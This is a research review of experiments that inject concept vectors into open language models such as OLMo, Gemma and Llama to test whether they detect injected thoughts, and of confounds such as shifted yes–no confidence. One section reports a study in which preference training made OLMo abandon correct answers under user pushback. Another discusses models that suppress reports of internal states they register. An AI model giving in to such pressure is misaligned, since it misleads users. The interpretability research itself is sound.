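
With f at 40 per cent and g at 29 per cent, the score is −11.6, almost the same as the SFT checkpoint's. These values are invented, but they show that ordinary garbling could produce a negative score in a model whose coherent answers are unaffected by the injection. Under Lederman and Mahowald's rule, which excludes garbled answers, the same model would score 0. An injected concept could also lower the score by diverting a coherent answer to another subject before the model says "Yes".

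The penalty depends on how often the model says "Yes". It is almost zero for a model with hardly any false positives, because g is multiplied by f, which is then close to zero. DPO could therefore raise the score from negative to about zero just by reducing false positives. The shuffled run scored +0.6, which is close to that level.

They cannot account for the rest. Something in these models does respond to injection, since the official DPO checkpoint scores nearly 10 points above zero and the retrained one more than 14. If anything, the garbling rule makes these scores too low, because some garbled answers may hide a detection.

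The simple threshold model from the Claude comparison gives a rough idea of whether the SFT checkpoint could have the same response to injections as the official DPO checkpoint, hidden by its readiness to say "Yes". If the DPO checkpoint has a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 10.8 per cent, an injection raises its internal signal by about 1.1 standard deviations. With the same increase and a threshold low enough to give a false positive rate of 40 per cent, the detection rate would be about 80 per cent and net detection about +40. Nearly two thirds of the answers in injection trials would have to be garbled to bring net detection down to −11.5. That is possible at strength 4, but the judge's rule seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

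So DPO probably adds some sensitivity, or at least makes the answer depend on a signal that the SFT checkpoint did not use. This is an inference from a simple model, and the rates of naming the concept support it less clearly. Standard DPO raised the rate of noticing and naming from 1.7 to 7 per cent, while SFT on either the preferred or the rejected answers raised it to 4.6 per cent. All three results are higher than the official DPO checkpoint's 3.5 per cent.

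SFT and DPO differ mainly in their false alarms. The model trained on the preferred answers noticed and named the concept in 4.6 per cent of injection trials, so its detection rate was at least about that high. Since its net detection was −13.5 percentage points, it must have claimed an injection in at least 18 per cent of control trials. It could name injected concepts about as well as the official DPO checkpoint, but its "Yes" was not evidence of an injection, because it said "Yes" more often in control trials than in injection trials.

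Even the points above zero could arise because DPO gives the model a firm habit of saying "No" and an injection disturbs that habit without the model noticing anything. Macar and colleagues found internal components in Gemma 3 27B that promote a default "No" and that injection suppresses, but this finding doesn't settle whether the suppression amounts to noticing anything.

A more direct measurement would be to record the yes–no logit difference in injection and control trials for each OLMo checkpoint, and calculate how often a random injection trial has a higher value than a random control trial. A model with no sensitivity would score 50 per cent however readily it answers "Yes", because moving the threshold for "Yes" doesn't change which of the two trials has the higher value. This measurement would also avoid the problem of garbled answers. If the SFT checkpoint scored as high as the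 DPO checkpoint, DPO would only have changed how the model uses the signal.

### What the preference pairs may pass on

A study of a different behaviour in OLMo suggests how coding or multilingual preference pairs could affect answers about injected thoughts. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then told them their correct answers were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. Yet only 11 examples in the preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded a model for abandoning a correct answer.

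The behaviour came from the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models would write y. DPO therefore trains the student towards anything that makes the larger model's answers different from the smaller one's, including traits that no single pair displays. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation among the students.

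These results closely resemble the detection results. Reversing the labels lowered the rate of giving in to 0.6 per cent, well below the rate after SFT. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive methods raised it at least as much as DPO. The researchers also failed to trace the effect to a small set of examples.

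Blank and colleagues did not test introspection, so what follows is conjecture. Qwen3 0.6B may be more likely than Qwen3 32B to accept a false suggestion, such as that someone has put a thought into its mind. If so, DPO would teach OLMo to claim this less often, even when the training pairs are about code, and reversing the pairs would teach it to claim this more often. This explains the drop in false positives more easily than any new sensitivity. The same method could test this by measuring the teachers' own false positive and detection rates, retraining OLMo with different pairs of teachers, and checking whether the students' rates follow the teachers' rates.

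If the conjecture is right, we can infer little about detection from the fact that a developer used DPO. In Tülu 3 8B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, the official DPO stage slightly reduced the tendency to give in. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, the tendency more than doubled. Detection could likewise depend on whose answers a developer trains the model to prefer, and Anthropic has not published this information for Claude.

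## Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training

Gemma 3 27B has no checkpoints between its base and instruct versions, so it can't be used to determine which stage of post-training matters. But it detects injected concepts much more often than OLMo does, and Google has released tools for studying its internal computations. Macar and colleagues used these tools to look for the parts of the instruct model that cause it to answer "Yes" in response to an injection, and then checked whether the base model has the same parts.

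### How often each version says "Yes"

The base model reported an injected thought in 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of trials with a concept injected at layer 37, depending on the injection strength (1, 2 or 4), and in 42.3 per cent of trials with no injection. Net detection at strength 4 was −2.7 points. Garbled answers in 6 per cent of injection trials would be enough to produce that deficit.

The base model's rate of "Yes" answers stays at about 40 per cent as the injection gets stronger. If the model detected injections and merely had a bias towards "Yes", the rate should rise, at least until the answers became garbled. The steady rate fits the suggestion that a base model is only continuing a plausible transcript.

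The instruct model reached a net detection of +38.2 points at strength 4, with no false positives. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts with 100 trials each, and detection varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and 63 never. It often detected vivid concepts such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. The concepts it never detected included abstract ones, such as irony and karma, but also concrete ones, such as pillows and silk. When "irony" was injected, the model reported detecting nothing, then wrote that it felt a bit like "a character in a philosophical joke".

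When the model detected an injected concept, it named the right one 47 per cent of the time for concepts it rarely detected and 66 per cent of the time for those it nearly always detected. It must therefore have both detected and named the concept in roughly 18 to 25 per cent of injection trials, close to the 20 per cent that Lindsey reported for Opus 4.1. The comparison is loose because the word lists and settings differ. Still, Gemma 3 27B is far less capable than Opus 4.1, so the result counts against the idea that only the best Claude models have this ability.

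The false positive rate of zero comes from a fairly narrow set of prompts, the trials numbered 1 to 10. With some numbers outside that range, the model reports injected thoughts when there are none. "Trial 30", for example, reliably makes it report apples. Singh and colleagues also reproduced most of Lindsey's result in Gemma 3 27B, but Gemma, like Llama and Qwen, could not tell injections from the study's misleading prompts.

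### Preference training closes little of the gap

DPO raised the net detection of OLMo's base model to +8.4 points. Macar and colleagues also ran DPO on Gemma's base model, using 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs and three values of β.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Net detection at strength 4, points |
|---|---|
| Base | −2.7 ± 1.2 |
| Base after DPO, β = 0.005 | +4.6 ± 0.9 |
| Base after DPO, β = 0.01 | +3.2 ± 0.8 |
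| Base after DPO, β = 0.1 | −4.9 ± 3.3 |
| Instruct | +38.2 ± 1.5 |

The best run closed about 7 of the 41 points between the base and instruct models, so most of the effect of Google's post-training is unexplained. Macar and colleagues suspect that Google's recipe includes stages or data that they cannot replicate. The remaining gap could come from a round of SFT, reinforcement learning, or far more preference training. It could also come from the preference pairs used in the run, which OLMo's developers assembled for a different model.

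The best value of β was also quite different for the two models. OLMo's SFT checkpoint did best at 0.1, where Gemma showed no detection. Gemma did best at a value twenty times smaller, which lets training change the model more before the training signal weakens. Perhaps Gemma's base model needs to change more before it behaves like an assistant, but three runs are too few to tell.

### Why one "Yes" direction is not enough

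Macar and colleagues tested whether the instruct model detects some concepts simply because their vectors point partly in a direction that makes it say "Yes". They took the average difference between the vectors the model often noticed and those it rarely noticed, then swapped the components along this direction between the two groups. Detection of the often-noticed concepts fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. When they kept that component and swapped the rest of the vector, detection fell almost as much, to 44.4 per cent, so the rest of the vector also matters.

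Another test used pairs of concepts. The experimenters subtracted one concept vector from the other, injected the difference, and then injected its opposite. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of often-noticed concepts and 3.2 per cent of pairs of rarely noticed ones. If reversing a push always reversed its effect, at most one of the two injections could push the model towards "Yes". Along at least some directions, then, the model must respond to the size of a push whichever way it points.

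### Evidence carriers and gates

Each layer of the model has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which then processes each token's activations separately. Macar and colleagues found that removing any one attention layer's contribution barely changed detection. The MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect of any component.

To see what the MLPs compute, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that breaks its work down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The ones for Gemma have about 262,000 features per layer. Macar and colleagues propose that two groups of these features produce detection, in the following steps:

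1. The experimenter adds a concept vector at layer 37.
2. Features that they call evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. They are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject.
3. The evidence carriers suppress features that they call gates, which lie in layers 45 to 61.
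4. Without an injection, the gates are active and favour "No". When the carriers suppress them, "No" loses support and the model can answer "Yes".

This arrangement can explain why opposite pushes both work. Let x be the size of a push along some direction, with a minus sign for the opposite way. A single feature responds to a push in one direction only, so detecting both takes two carriers, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If each lowers the gate by an amount w per unit of activity from a resting level b, the gate's activation is

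gate = max(0, b − w · max(0, x) − w · max(0, −x)) = max(0, b − w · |x|)

In a simplified example with two carriers, the gate's activation is highest when there is no injection and falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction, forming an upside-down V. The real gates show the same shape, although the real model combines hundreds of thousands of carriers.

The researchers found the gates by scoring each feature on how much it favours "Yes" over "No":

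score = [d · (u_yes − u_no)] × a

Here a is the feature's activation, d is the direction in which it changes the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions the model's last step uses to score "yes" and "no". The 200 features with the most negative scores were selected. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is active on ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

### Testing the circuit by intervention

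Correlations alone wouldn't show that the model uses these features, so Macar and colleagues changed them. In injection trials, they reset parts of the model to the values they have without an injection. "Ablating" the gates therefore means switching them back on, which should restore the "No". They also copied values from injection trials into control trials.

| Intervention | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
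|---|---|---|
| Return the layer-45 MLP to its average without injection | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Return the gates to their values without injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Return 441,000 evidence carriers to their values without injection | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy gate values from injection trials into control trials | about 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Copy carrier values from injection trials into control trials | about 0% | about 10.5% |

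The 200 gates account for about three quarters of the model's detections, while removing 441,000 carriers, about 7 per cent of all the features in these layers, eliminates slightly fewer. Some effect was inevitable because the researchers selected the gates for favouring "No". However, the 200 features that most strongly favour "Yes" had no measurable effect when the researchers treated them the same way. Detection in Gemma therefore seems to depend more on removing support for "No" than on adding support for "Yes".

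The researchers also found support for the link between carriers and gates. At strength 4, returning all the carriers to normal roughly doubled the top gate's activation, while doing the same to features they had ranked as having little influence on the gate made hardly any difference. This happened both for "trees", which the model noticed in 97 per cent of trials, and for "monuments", which it never noticed. So an injection activates the mechanism even when the model answers "No", and Macar and colleagues think the gates' activation doesn't fall far enough in those cases.

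That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Across concepts, the correlation between the top gate's activation and the detection rate is only −0.23, so this gate alone accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in detection rate. The activity of 4,500 features together predicted about 62 per cent of that variation.

Naming the concept depends much less on the gates than detection does. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim of detection, switching the gates back on lowered correct naming from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Returning the carriers to normal lowered it to 38.3 per cent, as expected if many of them carry information about the concept itself.

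### What attention contributes

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that a transcoder only approximates the model and that a judge may misgrade free-form answers. They instead studied attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and gave three smaller instruct models a task with a fixed set of answers. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens or nowhere, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer.

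Gemma 3 12B chose the right token in 66 per cent of injection trials on average, where chance for the ten positions is 10 per cent, and correctly answered "none" in 88 per cent of trials without an injection. These figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round. The model did worse than chance when the injected vectors were random ones of the same size.

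In Gemma, 32 attention heads in layers 21 to 28 influence whether the model reports any position, and two in layer 29 influence which position it reports. An experiment to separate these roles combined the outputs of the 32 heads from an injection at one token with the outputs of the two heads from an injection at another. Gemma named the token used for the two heads in 40 per cent of trials and the token used for the 32 heads in only 5 per cent.

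This result may not contradict the finding that attention hardly matters in the 27B model, because the experiments are quite different. Macar and colleagues removed attention one layer at a time, which could have let other layers make up for the loss, whereas Zou and colleagues changed a group of heads spread over eight layers. Saying where an injection occurred also requires the model to carry information from one token to another, which only attention does. The two papers also use "gate" differently. The gates in the MLPs support "No" until an injection suppresses them, while the 32 "gate heads" raise the rate of reports when they receive their values from an injection trial. Both studies find that different components determine whether the model reports an injection and what it says about it. Zou and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether post-training produced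 the gate heads.

### What the base model lacks

In the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the top gate's upside-down V is much weaker, and a layer-50 gate doesn't show one. The base model also has no equivalent of the layer-45 MLP. Changing any single component made no meaningful difference to how often the model claimed a detection. Macar and colleagues conclude that the circuit develops during post-training.

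The evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. The researchers used transcoders trained on the instruct model for both versions so that they could compare the same features, but the base model may do something similar with features that these transcoders represent poorly. Injections also don't change how often the base model says "Yes", so there is no detection for an intervention to remove, and the failure to find an important layer adds little to the behavioural result. The weaker gate pattern is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model answers.

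### A detector whose reports post-training holds back

Reducing the instruct model's refusal behaviour raised the share of injections it detected at strength 2 from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and raised its false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Macar and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts and that this suppresses true reports as well as false ones.

Under the threshold model used earlier for Claude and OLMo, the two versions could have exactly the same sensitivity. Suppose an injection at strength 2 raises an internal signal by 1.8 standard deviations. A model that says "Yes" only when the signal is more than 3 standard deviations above its control average would detect about 11 per cent of injections and give a false positive in one control trial in a thousand. Lowering the threshold to about 1.5 would raise the detection rate to 64 per cent and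 the false positive rate to 7 per cent. These rates are very close to those the researchers measured.

The same calculation does not work for the base model. With that signal and a false positive rate of 42 per cent, it should say "Yes" in about 95 per cent of injection trials, but it did so in about 40 per cent. Garbled answers could explain the gap only if they were more than half of the total, and the "Yes" rate would then probably vary with injection strength. Post-training therefore seems to make the model's answer depend on the injection, but also to make the model less likely to report one.

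The gates' default "No" and the reluctance associated with refusals appear to be at least partly separate. The version with reduced refusals still has the upside-down V, and its layer-45 MLP still matters most. But some evidence carriers were less closely related to detection in that version, so it may also use routes that the original doesn't. A lower threshold may therefore not be the whole explanation.

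Like Gemma, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detects more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model denies injections by default, although its middle layers carry a clear signal of them. This signal weakens towards the final layers.

### Outside the assistant role

The instruct model's detection might depend on its role as the assistant. Macar and colleagues tried five other formats with the same injections:

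- the same conversation as plain text, without the markers of the chat format;
- reversed roles, so that the "user" has to detect the injection;
- plain text with no roles at all;
- a dialogue in which Alice is the researcher and Bob is the AI;
- a request to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state.

Detection was weaker in the first three formats than in the usual one, but it remained clearly above zero, still with no false positives. The written scene and the dialogue between Alice and Bob led the model to report injected thoughts when there were none.

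The plain-text format can't be the main reason for the base model's 42 per cent false-positive rate. The base model had to take the test in that format, but the instruct model produced no false positives when tested in plain text.

The false claims in the fictional formats probably occur because a scene about an AI examining its own mind is more interesting if the AI finds something, so "Yes" is a good continuation with or without an injection. The base model may treat every version of the test as a scene to continue. If so, post-training adds, among other things, a speaker who answers about the present conversation and says "No" unless something interferes.

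The instruct model does not seem to claim detection just as a way to talk about the injected concept. When the prompt instructed it to choose any concept to discuss if it detected nothing, or penalised it for mentioning a concept, it still detected injections at a moderate rate without false positives.

### Created or elicited?

Macar and colleagues write that post-training develops the gating mechanism "rather than merely eliciting a pre-existing one", but in a shorter conference abstract they describe introspection as "largely elicited by post-training". These claims differ, because eliciting detection would mean that the base model already has a working detector it does not normally use, while creating detection would mean that pretraining alone never produces one.

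Much of what the model uses to detect injected concepts very probably comes from pretraining. Many evidence carriers are features for subjects such as geology or astronomy, which are clearly useful for predicting text. When the experimenters wrote the claim of detection for the base model, it named the injected concept more often at higher strengths, so information about the concept does reach its answers. A short run of DPO on about 5,000 pairs also produced a little detection, which would be surprising if training had to build the whole ability from scratch.

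The base model seems to lack a connection between those features and its answer to the question. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be read from its activations where the answer forms. The model could be trained to name the state without error. Yet none of the tested ways of asking for a report produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model can evidently lack a ready way to report a state even when that state influences it and is readable from its activations.

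Post-training is therefore better described as creating Gemma's link from injection to answer, and reducing refusals as eliciting reports from the instruct model. Macar and colleagues' trained bias vector, which also improves detection, is another case of eliciting, because they trained it on the instruct model. A stronger test would be to copy the layer-45 MLP from the instruct model into the base model, which has the same architecture. If the base model then began to distinguish injection trials from control trials, its earlier layers must already have supplied most of the evidence.

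It is less certain that the mechanism post-training created is specific to introspection. The gates respond to many ordinary uses of "no", such as "look no further" and "to no avail". If an injection weakens a general tendency to say "No", it should also make the model say "Yes" more often to questions unrelated to its thoughts.

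## Fourteen open models asked unrelated yes-or-no questions

An injected concept could make a model answer "Yes" simply by lowering its confidence in "No". Instruct models normally deny with high confidence that they have an injected thought, and almost any disturbance of their activations might weaken that confidence. If so, the same injection should also lower their confidence in answering "No" to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. Several researchers have tested this by injecting concepts while asking such questions. The results affect any comparison between training stages, because base models answer "No" with much less confidence than instruct models do.

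### Answer rates can hide a shift

Lindsey anticipated the objection and injected his concept vectors while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "No". The share of "Yes" answers didn't rise. Very strong injections made the answers incoherent, but injections at strength 2, which he used in many of his main trials, did not.

Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research organisation CNRS, considered this check too weak. In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), he tried a simplified version of the experiment on Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters. He asked it either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3. He recorded the yes–no logit difference (the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No") rather than counting answers. Stronger injections raised this difference similarly for both questions, and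 the effect varied between layers in the same pattern. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly.

To see why the choice of measure matters, let d be the yes–no logit difference and ignore all other answers. The probability of "Yes" is then

P("Yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If d starts at −3 and rises by 5, the probability of "Yes" goes from 5 to 88 per cent. If d starts at −10, the same rise takes the probability from 0.005 to 0.7 per cent, and the model still almost always answers "No". A model may well be surer that 1+1 isn't 3 than that nobody has injected a thought, so counting answers could miss a large shift on the control question. Godet found an injection strength at which Mistral answered "Yes" about the thought and "No" about the sum, although both logit differences were rising together. Lindsey reported only answer rates for his control questions, so they could have hidden a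 similar shift in Claude.

However, Godet's test differs from Lindsey's in that his prompt didn't explain what an injected thought was, and his main vector represented writing in capitals. A reader of Godet's post repeated the test on Gemma 2, at 9 and 27 billion parameters, with Lindsey's prompt and vectors for single words. With "sandwich" injected, the model answered "Yes" to the question about the thought, while its answer to the control question hardly changed. With "water" injected, the control answer also changed to "Yes". The larger model more often showed a clear difference between the two answers. These are selected examples, so they show that injection can affect the two answers differently, but not how often it does.

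Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found no separation between the effects of injection on detection questions and on unrelated questions in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept at the tokens of one sentence and then asked whether the model had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" was −3.96. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised this difference by 3.19, which increased the probability of "Yes" from about 2 to 32 per cent. The same injection raised the difference by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999.

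Most of the later injections in that experiment made the model slightly more confident in "No" on both kinds of question. So an injection that affects both kinds doesn't always reduce the model's confidence.

### An average of zero with a wide spread

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, extended the comparison to 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. He injected 50 concepts at seven depths, from 14 to 100 per cent of the way through each model, and at five strengths between 3.5 and 6, giving 1,750 combinations per model. The prompt explained the experiment as Lindsey's did, but the model had to answer only "YES" or "NO". He either asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought or asked it a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?"

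He then calculated a score from the logit differences:

shift = d with injection − d without injection

score = shift on the detection question − shift on the factual questions

A model that notices injections should have a positive score, because the injection would affect its answer about the thought more than its answer about the Earth. The mean was +0.013, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But some models had large scores in one direction or the other:

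| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.7B | +4.14 |
| Llama-3B | +3.27 |
| OLMo-7B | −2.79 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.83 |

One of the smallest Qwen models has the highest score and a Qwen model nearly twenty times its size has the lowest, so these two results are not evidence that larger models do better.

The narrow confidence interval is misleading if we want to know about open models in general. If each model counted as one observation, the four scores in the table would be enough to make the interval extend more than one unit on either side of the mean. The reported interval must treat individual injections or concepts as separate observations, so we can learn little from it about what another 14 models would do. The average near zero also doesn't describe any of the four models in the table.

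The individual scores are hard to interpret too, because they depend on how confident the model was before the injection. Suppose an injection shrinks every logit difference to a fraction k of its original size. Then

score = (1 − k) · (d_factual − d_detection)

where both values of d are from before the injection. With k = 0.1, a model that starts at −6 on the detection question and −9 on the factual one scores −2.7. A model that starts at −9 and −5 scores +3.6. Neither model detects anything, yet their scores are about as extreme as those in the table.

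Sridharan's data fit this explanation fairly well. The questions with the most negative starting values moved furthest towards "YES", regardless of topic. In many models, the injections that most affected the detection question also most affected the factual ones, though this correlation was weaker in Qwen-1.7B, Qwen-32B, Qwen-235B and OLMo-7B. A fairer test would use factual questions that start at the same logit difference as the detection question, so that shrinking alone would give a score of zero.

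Averaging over all depths also makes detection harder to find. An injection at 100 per cent of a model's depth leaves almost no layers to process it, so it can only change the final scores directly. Sridharan's averages include many settings at which nobody would expect success, while the headline rates from Lindsey and Macar's group come from the best settings.

### Asking about the wrong concept

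Sridharan next told the model that he might have injected a thought about a particular word, such as "oceans", and asked whether it had detected one. In some trials he injected that concept, and in others a very different one, such as "masquerades", chosen from the five whose vectors were least similar to its own. A model that could tell what had been injected should answer "YES" more readily when the concept matched the question.

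None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. Sridharan concludes that the models fail Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation, because they don't represent which thought they have.

That conclusion is too strong for the detection question. A model that detected only that something was unusual would respond equally to "oceans" and "masquerades", and so show no gap. Lederman and Mahowald's large models seem to detect injections in roughly this way, without identifying the concept. The mismatch test is good evidence that the "YES" doesn't depend on the content of the injection, but it doesn't distinguish an anomaly detector from a model that has merely become less confident in its "NO".

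### Reversing the right answer

A general push towards "YES" and a loss of confidence have the same effect on a question whose answer is "NO", but opposite effects on one whose answer is "YES". Sridharan therefore reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?"

| If an injection causes | "Is the Earth round?" moves towards | "Was this a control trial?" moves towards |
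|---|---|---|
| A general push towards "YES" | "YES" | "YES" |
| A loss of confidence | "NO" | "NO", if the model starts at "YES" |
| Detection and nothing else | Neither | "NO" |

The results were mixed:

- In Qwen-235B, both questions moved towards "NO". The answer about the control trial looks like detection until one sees that the model also became less sure that the Earth is round.
- The factual questions moved strongly towards "NO" in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B as well.
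- Qwen-14B also became less sure of the facts, but injection made it more inclined to say that there had been no injection.
- Gemma-1B moved towards "YES" on both.
- Mistral-123B moved towards "NO" on the control-trial question and towards "YES" on the factual ones. A loss of confidence can't explain that combination if the model began by answering the factual questions correctly.

When Sridharan plotted individual questions by their starting value, he found a clearer pattern, with large differences in either direction moving towards zero. He suspects that the mention of a control trial also confuses some models, which would explain the odd results on that question. This is plausible, but the overall explanation is less convincing than the plots suggest, because it needs a second, unspecified effect for several models.

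In Sridharan's account, the injection first pulls the yes–no difference towards zero, which sometimes produces a "Yes". The concept vector stays active while the model continues writing, and then makes the concept's name a likely next word. Pearson-Vogel replied that leaving the injection on while the model answers causes much of the noise in Sridharan's measurements. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues remove the injection before the question, so an active vector can't supply the name in their experiments.

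Her objection is right about naming, but removing the injection early doesn't necessarily solve the problem with "Yes". Hahami and colleagues also injected only into tokens before the question, and Llama's answers about thoughts and about facts still moved together.

### The same disturbance in a base and an instruct model

Shrinking the yes–no difference could make post-training appear to create detection when it has only made the model more confident in its "No". Suppose an injection reduces every yes–no difference to a tenth of its size in both a base model and its instruct version. The starting values in this example are invented but roughly match the false positive rates of Gemma 3 27B.

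| | Difference without injection | "Yes" without injection | Difference with injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.3 | 43% | −0.03 | 49% |
| Instruct model | −6 | 0.2% | −0.6 | 35% |

The injection does exactly the same thing to both models, and neither notices it. But the instruct model seems to detect a third of the injections with almost no false positives. The base model has many false positives, and its net detection is less than 7 points, which a few garbled answers could wipe out. An experimenter who looked only at these rates would wrongly conclude that post-training had given the model the ability to notice injected concepts.

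A false positive rate near zero is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the model doesn't say "Yes" all the time, but when a model starts out confident in "No", a loss of confidence can produce a large rise in "Yes" answers.

This affects the interpretation of OLMo's checkpoints. Under the threshold model, DPO seemed to have added some sensitivity, because an equally sensitive SFT checkpoint should have had much higher net detection. If the logit difference shrinks instead, a rise in "Yes" answers from 1 to 10.8 per cent, roughly what DPO's checkpoint showed, corresponds to a change from −4.6 to −2.1, or to 46 per cent of its original size. The same shrinkage would raise the "Yes" rate of a model with a 40 per cent false positive rate only to about 45 per cent.

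Garbled answers in a little over a third of injection trials would then be enough to produce the SFT checkpoint's net detection of −11.5 points, whereas the threshold model required nearly two thirds. So the two checkpoints could respond to injections in the same way, with DPO changing only how firmly the model says "No". To settle the matter, the researchers would need to compare logit differences between injection and control trials at each checkpoint, and also ask factual questions with similar starting values. The factual questions are needed because shrinking a negative difference toward zero raises it in every injection trial.

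### Where shrinking falls short

Shrinking a negative difference towards zero can never make "Yes" more likely than "No". In the experiments by Macar and colleagues, however, the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials. Something other than shrinking must have made "Yes" more likely than "No" for that concept.

In a looser version of the objection, each concept vector might weaken the "No" and also push slightly towards "Yes" or "No" for reasons specific to that vector. Some concepts would then produce "Yes" nearly always and others never, as they did in Gemma.

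Macar and colleagues' swapping experiments make it unlikely that a single "Yes" direction explains detection, since detection depended on the rest of the vector too. They also found that injections in opposite directions can both trigger detection. This is consistent with the model losing confidence in its "No", because if any large disturbance weakens that answer, the direction shouldn't matter much. In Gemma, the gate features that support the default "No" lose activation whichever direction the injection takes.

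The concepts that Gemma detects most often provide a little evidence against confusion as the cause of detection. Macar and colleagues found that the average difference between often-detected and rarely detected concepts favours the words "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous". We would expect the opposite if detection came from injecting something like confusion. This isn't decisive, because a vector can disturb a model's answers without representing the idea of confusion. They also ruled out the length of a concept vector as the reason Gemma detects some concepts more often than others.

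Random vectors are another possible check. Opus 4.1 rarely detected them, but Godet found that they affected his small models about as much as concept vectors did. The models might differ, but random vectors are an imperfect control in either case. Later layers respond more to directions that represent something, so a concept vector could disturb a model's confidence more than a random vector of the same length.

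Lederman and Mahowald looked at logits in the middle layers of two of the largest open models. Even in trials where the models answered "No", injection raised the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" on the detection question, often by a factor of ten or more. On ordinary questions with the answer "No", injection substantially lowered that ratio. Shrinking would raise the ratio in both cases, so it can't be the main effect in these models, at least in the layers examined.

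### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the more general problem behind this dispute. If an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, this does not prove that the report depends on the state. The intervention may have changed the report by another route that bypasses the state.

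Training a model to take risks, for example, might also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model would then describe itself correctly, but it would keep giving that description even if it stopped preferring risk. Similarly, a hint in a prompt could influence a model's reasoning and separately cause the model to mention the hint, so the mention would be true but would not be a report on the reasoning.

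Naming an injected concept has the same weakness, because a "bread" vector directly makes the word "bread" more likely. Morris and Plunkett thought that detection avoided this weakness. A vector for bread or capital letters is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so they saw no way for it to cause the claim "I detect an injected thought" without the model registering its changed state. They therefore called Lindsey's experiment the only one they knew of that effectively ruled out causal bypassing. They later added a note saying that even the detection question might not avoid the problem.

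With a yes-or-no question, weakening one answer automatically favours the other, so a vector can produce a correct report without meaning "injection". They hadn't seen this possibility. Their argument would be stronger if the question had many possible answers, only one of which fit the particular injection.

### Asking where the thought is

Godet's second post, *Introspection via localization* (2025), uses such a question. He showed a model five short sentences and injected a concept at the tokens of one of them. He then wrote the beginning of the model's answer, which said that it detected an injected thought located in "SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply the number.

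A model that had only lost confidence would spread its answers more evenly and be right about 20 per cent of the time. A preference for a particular number wouldn't raise its accuracy, because Godet injected each vector at all five sentences in turn. Models with about a billion parameters did better than chance, and accuracy rose steadily with size in the models he tested, all of which had fewer than about 32 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B reached 98 per cent with injections at layer 18 of 62. Although this is the best result from a search over layers and rests on only 50 predictions, it is far too high to be luck.

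Hahami and colleagues ran a version with ten sentences on Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose yes-or-no answers had shown no sign of detection. It identified the sentence with the injection in up to 88 per cent of trials, where chance was 10 per cent. They also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence, and the model was right up to 83 per cent of the time.

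Hahami and colleagues traced this ability to the attention heads. When they injected a concept at layer 2, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the correct sentence in every trial. The model then took many more layers to turn that information into an answer, while the disturbance faded. They think this explains why the model could locate only early injections. Accuracy was at or below chance for injections from layer 11 onwards.

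These results show that a small model can use information about an injection even when its "Yes" or "No" answer doesn't reflect it. Godet had doubted that such models could introspect, and the results changed his mind. He suggests that the models may detect injections but suppress reports of them. That would fit the finding that Gemma reports injections more often when researchers weaken its refusals.

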